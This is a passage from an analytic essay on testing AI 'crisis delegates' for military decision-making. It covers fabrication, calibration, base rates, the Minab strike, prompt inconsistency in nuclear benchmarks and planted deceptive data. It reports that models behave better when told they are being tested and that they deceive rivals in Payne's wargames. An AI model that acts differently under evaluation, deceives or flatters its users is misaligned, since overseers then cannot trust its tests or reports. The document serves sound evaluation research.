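In early training a model learns to predict text. It gets very good at spelling, because the same patterns recur in billions of sentences. But no pattern tells it the birthday of an obscure person. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with what looks like an easier task, telling true statements from plausible false ones. They prove that a model which is bad at the second must also be bad at the first. Leaving out some small correction terms, and assuming a test in which half the statements are true,

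rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in telling true from false

The estimate is more concrete for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been through pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A fact such as what a particular ship is carrying this week doesn't appear in the training text at all.

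Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Developers compete on these tests, so they end up training models to guess well.

Kalai and colleagues suggest changing the scores. A test could announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is then

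p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points. This is much closer to the position of a commander, for whom a false report about a Chinese ship is far worse than no report.

OpenAI, where Kalai and Nachum work, published a comparison in September 2025 that shows how misleading the usual scoring can be. On a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time, and almost never declined to answer. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time and wrong 26% of the time, and declined the rest. Scored only on right answers, the older model was slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong ones. Both models are now out of date. The Maritime Executive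 writes that recent frontier models are less likely to make things up but still do it, though this is a general impression rather than a measurement.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a well-written fabrication can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. The problem gets worse when another model does the grading. Research by Sharma and colleagues, cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), found that raters also prefer answers that agree with them. This second preference should especially worry an intelligence office. If an analyst asks whether any of the cargo could be meant for a nuclear programme, a model that tends to agree with its user will lean towards yes. The public accounts don't include the question the analyst asked.

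Some researchers think that fabrication can't be eliminated, and *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. The proof is less of a concern for crisis delegates, because they don't have to answer every possible question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never fabricates if it looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. But a delegate that declined whenever its sources fell short would give no answer for much of a crisis, just when its government most wanted one, and officials would be tempted to switch to a delegate that answers on weaker evidence.

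Giving a model documents to read should reduce fabrication, since it no longer has to rely on what it learned in training, but it doesn't prevent misreading. The chatbot in the ship case had the manifest details and the intercepts and still got the cargo wrong. A low error rate on trivia, or on summaries of a single document, is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will combine forty intercepts with a list of goods.

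### Does the model know when it is guessing?

Fabrication would be much less dangerous if models gave low confidence to the claims they make up. This is a matter of calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often claims are true. If a well-calibrated delegate makes a hundred claims and gives each an 80% chance of being true, about eighty will be true.

The evidence on how well models are calibrated is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could judge their own answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, however, describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right.

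Both findings may hold, because calibration depends heavily on the conditions. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, but a delegate has no complete list of what might be in a crate. Later training can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a result for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Its confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before the training stage that rewards preferred answers, and the match was visibly worse afterward.

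Researchers often measure a model's confidence as a probability inside the model, but an analyst sees only the text it produces. When a chatbot writes "almost certainly", that phrase is also generated text and needn't reflect the internal probability. A delegate's builders could display the probability next to each claim, but they would have to test whether it was a reliable guide to the accuracy of those claims.

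### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate tool can raise mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. In a hypothetical example, a navy uses a model to screen ships' papers for nuclear cargo, which one ship in 10,000 carries. The model flags 95% of the ships carrying nuclear cargo and 0.5% of the rest.

Out of a million ships, 100 have the cargo and the model flags 95 of them. The other 999,900 are innocent, and it flags about 5,000 of those. So the chance that a flagged ship really has nuclear cargo is

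95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

An officer who knows only that the model correctly clears 99.5% of innocent ships could easily board a ship because the model flagged it, even though 98 out of 100 flags are wrong.

How much a second check helps depends on whether it repeats the first model's mistakes. If the navy uses a different method with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 correct flags and only 25 of the 5,000 false ones. If the navy instead has the same model reread its own output, the model may well repeat its mistakes. If it repeats a false flag 90% of the time and a correct one every time, it will confirm all 95 correct flags and about 4,500 false ones.

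| Check | Guilty ships flagged | Innocent ships flagged | Chance a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Second, independent check | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Same model rereads its output | 95 | 4,500 | 2.1% |

Rereading is nearly worthless here, although "checked twice" sounds the same to a busy officer in both cases. An independent check is harder to get than it seems. A colleague who reads the finished report without the manifest is mostly checking the prose, and even one who has the manifest may give too much weight to the machine's conclusion. Photographs of the ship being loaded or the seller's records would be better, because the chatbot's error can't have affected them.

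The starting figure matters as much as the error rates. Analysts don't usually pick ships at random. If earlier intelligence had singled out a group of ships in which one in a hundred carried nuclear cargo, a single flag would put a ship's chance of carrying it at about 66%. That figure holds only if the earlier intelligence is independent of the evidence the model used. If the same intercept makes the analyst suspicious and then leads the model to flag the ship, the navy has counted the intercept twice.

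The same arithmetic applies to human analysts, but they can't read a million manifests, and the ability to search that widely is a large part of a model's appeal. Fortune (2024) describes an early case where a Silicon Valley firm used AI on unclassified data about Chinese fentanyl trafficking and found twice as many suspect companies as human analysts working alone. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, still advised treating such models like a "crazy, drunk friend". A tool like this can be very useful for producing leads that people will investigate later, even if most of them are false, but it becomes dangerous when people will launch an aircraft on the strength of a single lead.

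### The school at Minab

In late February 2026, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the number of children killed at an estimated 120, and the House Democrats' letter puts it at 123. The known causes differ from those in the case of the Chinese ship, though the two are often cited together as AI failures.

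The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report on what investigators found. The United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop its targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The New York Times found that the imagery was seven years old.

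The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, although the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Minab entry was not an isolated case, since some of the target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

Anthropic's Claude was in use at the time as part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The senators' letter cites reports of an "AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data". But the reported findings concern a missed note and unconnected databases. They don't establish that Maven or Claude picked the school, and a person using the same records could have picked it too.

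It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Lawmakers asked whether a human had verified this target and, according to Air Force Times, were still waiting for an official explanation.

The accounts don't entirely agree about the warning, either. Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency's summary of CNN's coverage, says American commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. That is hard to reconcile with a note that never reached them, unless there were two warnings. If commanders did know the intelligence was out of date, better software would not have been enough.

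Minab is an example of a human error that a crisis delegate could inherit. A delegate that looked up the building in the target database would have found it listed as a naval facility, and could have cited the official entry with high confidence. It wouldn't have fabricated or misread anything, because the record itself was wrong. Replacing the humans with a delegate wouldn't prevent this kind of failure if the delegate relied on the same records.

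A delegate with access to both systems, however, might have found the 2019 note in seconds. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hope for similar tools, such as an automatic comparison with public services like Google Maps that flags anomalies for a person to review. That would be a real improvement on the people who reviewed the building repeatedly and never saw the note. But somebody would first have to connect the databases, and ordinary software could then do much of the searching too. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven and later its AI centre, told the newspaper that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

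### Checks that an assessor can run

An assessor can test a proposed delegate for most of these faults in advance. The simplest test is to trace claims to their sources. The assessor takes a sample of the delegate's reports, splits them into single claims and asks for the passage behind each one. A claim with no passage behind it is a fabrication. If the passage exists but doesn't support the claim, the delegate has misread it. It helps to ask an expert who hasn't seen the delegate's conclusion what the passage means, since someone who has just read "enrichment equipment" will interpret an entry for vacuum pumps differently. When a conclusion combines several sources, the delegate should have to set out each step so that the expert can check it separately.

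Tracing the claim to its source would not have saved the school in Minab, because the two matched. So the assessor should also record how old each source is and whether a second, independent source agrees with it. They should check whether the delegate has removed doubts the reader needs, for example by changing "may" in an intercept to "is" in its report.

The assessor can also plant falsehoods. They can ask about a ship that doesn't exist, where the right answer is that there is no record of it, or change one line of a real manifest so that it contradicts the port's records and see whether the delegate notices. They can also ask the same question twice, once neutrally and once in a way that hints at the answer the analyst hopes for. If the delegate reports nuclear cargo only in the second case, it is telling analysts what they want to hear. These tests cover honest mistakes, and an enemy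 who plants false material to deceive the delegate is a harder problem.

Such tests need to be large. If a delegate clears n innocent manifests without a single false flag, the assessor can be about 95% confident that its true rate of false flags is below 3/n. Six hundred clean results show only that the rate is probably below 0.5%, the rate in the example where 98% of flags were wrong. For at least half the flags in that example to be right, the rate would have to be below about one in 10,500, and showing this would take more than 31,000 innocent manifests without an error. A program can get through that many in a test, which is an advantage over people, but somebody still has to check that every manifest is innocent.

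To measure calibration, the assessor records the delegate's confidence in each claim before anyone checks the answer. The claims then go into groups by confidence, and the assessor compares each group's stated confidence with the share that proved true. A common summary is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = Σ (claims in group / all claims) × |share true − stated confidence|

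Suppose a delegate makes 200 claims at 60% confidence, of which 120 are true, and 100 claims at 95% confidence, of which 85 are true. The first group is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident by 10 percentage points, so the average error is only about 3 points. But all of the error is in the claims a commander would be most likely to act on. An assessor should look at the most confident claims separately, and should expect to need several hundred of them to distinguish 99% accuracy from 97%.

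The assessor needs to know both whether the delegate is well calibrated and how often it gives ships carrying nuclear cargo a higher probability than ships that aren't. In the earlier example, a tool that gave every ship a one-in-10,000 chance of carrying nuclear cargo would be perfectly calibrated but would never find any.

The hardest part of testing a delegate is establishing the correct answers. They can't come from the same database the delegate reads, or a mistake like the one at Minab will count as correct. Old cases such as the *Yinhe* and Petrov's false alarm are convenient, but a model may already know how they ended. Recent cases that never became public are better, and a government has more of those than any outside researcher.

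Human analysts should take at least part of the same test, on the same files. A 2% error rate in reading manifests is a reason to reject a delegate if experienced analysts misread 1%, and a reason to consider it if they misread 5%.

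## Failures in situations unlike those of training and testing

A delegate that passes a test on ships' papers has shown that it can read papers like those in the test. In a crisis, it may face something quite different. This problem is called distribution shift.

Such a shift can make a good score misleading. Suppose a delegate errs on 2% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and one test case in a hundred is unfamiliar. Its error rate in the test is

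0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 2.3%

If half the judgements it makes in a crisis are unfamiliar, the same delegate's error rate rises to

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%

Serious crises are especially hard to prepare an AI delegate for, because they are rare and each one brings new leaders, weapons and grievances. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war. League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that this leaves no data on how anyone makes decisions once a crisis gets that far. Human leaders have no experience of nuclear war either, so the lack of data is a reason to doubt their judgment as well as an AI delegate's.

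Models seem to do best in the kinds of conflict that have been written about most. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decision-making, every model was most accurate on conventional wars between states, probably because histories and manuals cover them well. Scores were lower for urban and hybrid warfare, where it is often unclear who is a combatant. The leading commercial models still scored above 0.65 in very complex scenarios, while small models built to run on portable hardware scored below 0.25 in all but the simplest. Unfamiliarity may not explain all of the drop in urban and hybrid warfare, since people find city fighting harder too.

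Three failures matter most for a crisis delegate. It can repeat a familiar answer even though the facts have changed, change its answer when only the wording has changed, and behave differently in testing than in use.

### Reciting a familiar story

League and Dawson had language models play Napoleonic wargames. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The real Napoleon invaded that year and lost most of his army, so a model reasoning about its position should sometimes have decided against invading. League and Dawson mention the result only briefly and don't give the number of games, so the evidence is largely anecdotal.

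*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) took 11 kinds of task that models did well and changed a rule in each while keeping the reasoning the same. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base nine, where the number after 8 is written 10. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 15 is 42, but in base nine it is 43. GPT-4 got 98.2% of ordinary sums right and 38.6% of base-nine sums.

To check whether GPT-4 had misunderstood the rule, the researchers asked it which number comes next in base nine, and it was right 90% of the time. So it could usually state the new rule but often failed to apply it. The same thing happened when they described a programming language identical to Python except that it counts positions in a list from one instead of zero. GPT-4's accuracy at working out what a short program would do fell from 73.5% to 24.8%.

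In a logic test closer to a crisis, models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from premises that researchers had rewritten to contradict common sense. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% with the original premises to 82.7% with the rewritten ones. In a further analysis, models did better when the premises were true and when the right answer matched their prior judgment of whether the conclusion was true. A delegate with this bias would reason worst from reports that are surprising but correct, such as news that a hostile army has come to the border to repair a bridge.

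GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models would probably do far better at base nine. Wu and colleagues also don't treat reciting and reasoning as opposites. Models that were better at the normal tasks were mostly better at the altered ones too, which suggests that some of their skill carries over. Worked examples helped a lot. GPT-4 got 88.4% of base-nine sums right after seeing 16 of them, but nobody can give a delegate worked examples of a kind of crisis that has never happened.

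People also fall back on familiar patterns instead of reasoning about the case at hand, as Anthony Eden may have done when he saw Nasser as another Hitler. Wu and colleagues suspect that people can adapt to unfamiliar rules if they have enough time to think and revise. This human advantage matters most in a crisis, but it may also be smallest then because leaders often don't have that time.

A milder form of reciting is expecting the rival to behave like a textbook state. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. The model combined legal claims, an export ban and deniable underwater operations in ways the attachés recognised as Russian. But it escalated in measured steps, never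 made a direct nuclear threat and at one point proposed an environmental conference, while the experts expected more volatility and risk-taking from the Kremlin.

A delegate that forecasts a rival this way will fail to predict a leader who lashes out after a humiliation. However, this was one game, and the model's instructions rewarded caution by penalising escalation. Wolfe thinks training on a broad mass of text also pushes models towards reasonable, consensus-style behaviour, but the game's results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

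### A new goal

League and Dawson also simulated a nuclear crisis in three versions. A long and bitter border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had become a military confrontation. In the first version, the models set their own aims. They staged some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, and the balance shifted slightly in its favour. Both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

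League and Dawson are careful about concluding that the goal caused the escalation, although that is the obvious reading, because they ran each version only a few times. A model that uses nuclear weapons in 30% of games will avoid using them in three games in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so we can learn little from a few games without nuclear use.

League and Dawson's results cast some doubt on the usual explanations for escalation. Kenneth Payne, whose simulated crises nearly always involved nuclear signalling, attributes escalation to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame training text that is full of deterrence theory and coercion. League and Dawson suspect the games are responsible. But their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players had no assigned goals at first, and they could write any move they liked, while Payne's chose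 from a menu. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario on one fixed version of a model, varying only the goals and the form of the moves. This would be cheap and would show whether earlier studies measured the models' own tendencies or the effects of the games.

An assessor doesn't need to wait for the answer. A government in a border dispute will presumably instruct its delegate to settle the dispute on the government's terms, so if the assessor tested the delegate without a goal, the calm results came from a different situation. It also matters why Red escalated. Red may have correctly foreseen Blue's response and accepted the consequences, in which case it was obeying a reckless order, or it may have miscalculated by expecting Blue to give in. To tell these apart, the assessor has to record the delegate's forecasts as well as its moves.

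### The same question in different words

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models on the Taiwan Strait crisis that Lamparth had earlier used to compare models with experts. The models wrote their advice to the president without a list of options to choose from. For each simulation, the researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared every pair.

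They scored each pair with software that measures how much two texts differ in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores in between, they altered ordinary answers. Swapping in synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging the sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. They counted scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning, and all five models typically scored above that.

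However, two answers can get a high score even when both are fairly cautious. In a pair from GPT-4 that scored 0.73, one answer proposed talks through the United Nations and withdrawing a damaged destroyer. The other proposed a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline, $200 million for automated ship defences and permission to use flares against Chinese boats. A president would still notice the difference between these proposals.

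Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. Shrivastava and colleagues tested models at zero with 20 versions of the prompt that all meant the same thing, and the answers still differed. For most of the models, rewording the prompt at temperature zero caused about as much variation as keeping the wording fixed at a temperature of 0.2. That is much less than they found at the usual setting of 1, but a tester could still miss it. A tester who repeats one prompt will get the same answer every time and may conclude that the delegate is reliable, when an officer who phrases the question differently would get another answer.

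These models are all old, four of the five came from OpenAI, and the study covered one kind of crisis. The best recent evidence is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The software shuffled these options each time.

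All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, some not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
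| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Requiring all five answers to match is a demanding standard. If a model gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt, all five would match on only about 44% of prompts (0.85⁵). At least four would match on about 84% of prompts, but the real figure was 67%. The models must have been consistent on some prompts and very inconsistent on others. An assessor most needs to find the inconsistent scenarios, and an average doesn't identify them.

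The nuclear answers were overwhelmingly threats, and every model recommended actual nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often, so a consistent delegate isn't necessarily safe. 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts where it had also given a non-nuclear answer, so the answer someone got by asking once depended partly on chance.

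Three of the eight models gave nuclear answers more often when the scenario included added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, while the other five models showed no significant change. The added sentences give some information, so a small shift could be reasonable. Changing the country being advised had a larger effect, with models recommending nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and good advice might reflect them. The order of the options made little difference in the escalation scenarios, but in arms control Llama picked the second of two options 65% of the time.

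Whether a model launches a nuclear strike can depend on the language it is working in. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise Alpha, a nuclear-armed country competing for resources with a neighbour that couldn't retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of 30 runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was already winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones.

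The Japanese prompts were machine translations, so they may have differed subtly from the English ones. To check this, Touchent kept the English prompt from the version where Alpha was winning and added an instruction about which language to reason in. Without the instruction, the model launched 40% of the time. It launched 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese and 93% when told to reason in English, which it was presumably doing anyway. A tester could easily overlook an instruction like that.

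The language made little difference to five of the other models, which launched in most runs in every language. Touchent had to present the problem as an academic game because several models refused to discuss a real strike. The game's rules left nothing uncertain, so these launches aren't miscalculations in the sense used here. But a government that tested a delegate only in English would not know what the delegate would advise officials who work in Japanese.

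*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reasonably argues that nobody should expect a model to be unaffected by every possible phrasing, and that stable patterns matter more. In its 320 games, having more than two powers made war more likely for all four models tested, by between 5 and 30 percentage points, although the models differed greatly in how warlike they were to begin with. Agreement on the direction may be enough for a researcher studying what makes war more likely. But a government has to live with one decision in one crisis, so it needs to know how likely its own delegate is to attack.

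### Under test and in use

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country that was considering a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Each prompt gave five forecasts: the chance of success, support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each forecast was either low or high, giving 32 combinations. Every model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination and then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the top of the prompt.

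That sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing. The drops ranged from 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which fell to almost zero.

The reasons behind the ratings also appeared to change. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the rating for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. This happened mostly because considerations in favour of war lost influence, not because the models gave more weight to civilian victims. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of ratings, the effect of likely success fell from 1.14 to 0.79 standard deviations, while the effect of civilian victims went from 0.81 to 0.88, a difference that could be chance.

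The experiment doesn't show that any model was hiding its real intentions. The added sentence is blunt, and a model could take it as an instruction to give human values more weight. Chupilkin can't say which of its words produced the effect. The prompt without the sentence also looks a lot like a test because it neatly lists lows and highs, so nobody knows how the same models would answer if they believed the war was real. "Low" and "high" are vague too, and a model might respond quite differently to 500 deaths than to 50,000.

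Even so, the practical problem is serious, because a delegate may behave better when it knows it is being tested. If higher scores mean worse behavior, a delegate that scores 7 on an announced safety test could score nearer 20 in ordinary use. People also behave better when an inspector is present, but others have watched a general work for decades, while the evidence about a new model comes mostly from tests.

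Tests are also shorter than crises. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated conflicts run with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and estimates the civilian casualties each chosen strike would risk. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A single-question test would have captured only the more careful early behaviour.

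### People are inconsistent too

Defenders of AI delegates can fairly reply that officials change their minds, and that two ambassadors will read the same cable differently. Experts can be inconsistent even in calmer work. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compares how human experts and models assessed people with neurodevelopmental disorders. Neither group showed a significant link between how well they judged someone to function and whether they granted disability benefits. The models scored much higher than the experts on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, but the highest-scoring models were no more consistent.

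Models may vary less than people do. In *CogGym* (2026), which compares human and machine answers on psychological tasks, repeated runs of GPT-5.2 had 72% of the spread found among human participants. The figure was 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. On the nuclear benchmark, the same model often gave different answers to the same question, but Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, and people's answers might have varied even more.

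But this comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because it sets one model asked many times against many people asked once. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give the same officials the same crisis twice, some weeks apart, and count how often they changed their advice. Neither Jensen's team nor Shrivastava's did this, so their results can't show whether a delegate is less consistent than the person it would replace.

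According to *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret words such as "only" and "even", differences between runs of a model are noise around one fixed judgement, whereas differences between people reflect real differences in understanding. If five ambassadors disagree, one of them may know something the others don't, but five runs of a model all have the same training and briefing.

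This is why repetition can't expose a constant bias. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 20%, and a delegate's forecasts average 35% and typically vary by 10 points from run to run. If an officer averages n runs, the typical error is

√(15² + 10²/n)

A single run is off by about 18 points. Averaging a hundred runs reduces the error to 15.03, but no number of runs would reduce it below 15. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who weighs a steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale and gets a very precise wrong answer. The officer may be worse off than before, because a hundred similar forecasts look like strong evidence.

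If ten human analysts were each typically off by 18 points and their errors were unrelated, their average would typically be off by only about 6 (18/√10). People share biases, including the hawkish ones that Kahneman and Renshon list, so the actual improvement would be smaller. Switching models helps a little, though different models can also share a bias. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), open-ended answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models.

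To detect a bias in a model, an assessor needs something outside the model to compare it with. League and Dawson suggest human players, historical cases and simple games that have a mathematically best strategy. They admit that none of these fully solves the problem. The human players may be wrong, the model may remember the historical cases, and it may do well at solvable games but badly in real crises.

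### A test plan

An assessor should first separate changes that ought to alter the delegate's advice from those that ought not to. The advice shouldn't depend on the wording, the language, the order of the options or a notice that the場 situation is a test. New facts, a different deadline or a different goal often should change it. A delegate that always recommends waiting would pass any test of consistency but would be useless if its country were really under attack.

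To test the effect of rewording, officers should independently write the same situation report in their own style, in every language the delegate will encounter. Half the prompts should mention a test, and the rest should look like ordinary traffic. The assessor should run each version several times at the sampling temperature the delegate will use in service.

Changing the facts of a historical case can show whether a model is reciting the record. League and Dawson propose starting with the exact case and changing it bit by bit to find the point where the model stops following history. An assessor could add Wu and colleagues' check by asking the delegate to state the changed fact before it gives advice. For example, the new version might say that Russia has offered France everything France wanted. If the delegate can't report this, it has misread the briefing. If it reports the offer correctly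 but still recommends marching on Moscow, with no reason that fits the new facts, it is probably reciting.

Deadlines and goals need testing together, because either can change the result. A change in timing alone turned GPT-5.2 from a pacifist into a nuclear hawk in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The assessor could combine three deadlines with three goals, such as "avoid war", "hold the border" and "settle the dispute on our terms". With 50 scenarios, ten wordings, five runs, and versions with and without the test notice, that comes to

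50 × 10 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 45,000 answers

This is roughly what Jensen and colleagues collected from each of their models, so it is easily achievable. Some scenarios should also run for many turns, since the behaviour Drinkall found appeared late.

It is harder to say how much variation should disqualify a delegate. Jensen and colleagues don't set an acceptable level, and a single figure for all scenarios would be a mistake. Some crises are close calls on which experienced officials would disagree, and a delegate whose answers vary in those cases may be accurately reflecting the uncertainty. Such variation could be allowed in an adviser, provided the officer sees the full spread of its answers rather than just one.

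The standard should be strict where a panel of officials, working separately, agrees that force would be wrong. A full delegate should fail if harmless rewording makes it attack in such a case, however good its average. By the 3/n rule used for the manifests, a government that will tolerate one such attack in 1,000 decisions needs about 3,000 test decisions with no such attack, drawn from many different scenarios. Three thousand runs of one border dispute would show that the delegate is safe in that dispute, but would reveal little about how it would act in others. The delegate should also fail if it ignores changes that the panel agrees are decisive, as the model playing France apparently did.

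A pass applies only to the version tested, with the instructions it had at the time. League and Dawson want researchers to keep fixed copies of models because companies update them without warning. The Pentagon's aim of putting new models into service within 30 days of release conflicts with this, because the whole plan would have to be repeated, with officials taking time to judge the scenarios, before each new model could be trusted with anything.

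## Deception by a rival

A rival who wants a delegate to go wrong can choose the moment, whereas an honest mistake can happen at any time. Suppose Tesk plans to cross the river this time and wants Orland's delegate to miss it. Tesk could openly hold a river exercise every weekend for two months, until Orland stops reacting, and then cross on the ninth weekend. An experienced officer might fall for this as easily as a machine would. Tesk could instead interfere with the data, for example by hiding a sentence in a document that the delegate will read, or by painting its trucks in a pattern that Orland's software labels as buses, though a sentry with binoculars would still see trucks.

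A rival's staged behaviour counts against AI delegates only if it fools them more often than it fools people. Interference with the delegates themselves is mostly a new danger, because it exploits weaknesses that people don't have.

### Payne's tournament

The fullest evidence on staged behaviour comes from Kenneth Payne's nuclear tournament, which he reported in *AI Arms and Influence* in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and in the other three games a model played a copy of itself. One country had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army and a risk-taking leader.

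On each turn, a model forecast its rival's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but each also had a hidden value between −95 and 1,000. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Because these rules rewarded escalation, the tournament is a better test of how models deceive and misread each other than of how warlike they are.

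Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing the choice with an option one to three steps higher. The software disclosed the accident to that model but showed its rival only the action.

Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that he was surprised by how easily the models grasped deception. Claude was the most skilful. At the low end of the scale, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. In the middle range, from a nuclear test to the use of one battlefield weapon, it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. In one game it signalled that it would move battlefield nuclear weapons forward, then threatened the rival's cities. Its opponents could see its last five signals and actions but mostly failed to adjust. Some of these mismatches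 may have been accidents, because the published figures appear to record actions after the accident rule was applied, not the model's original choices.

### How GPT-5.2 surprised its rivals

Nine games were open-ended, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. At the deadline, the side with more territory won. The table leaves out games between copies.

| Model | Open-ended games (won–lost) | Deadline games (won–lost) |
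|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

In Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with deadlines. Without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and then showed it. Payne writes that its opponents learned to trust this passivity and escalated safely beyond the point where it would follow. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 behaved the same way for most of the game and then escalated sharply near the end.

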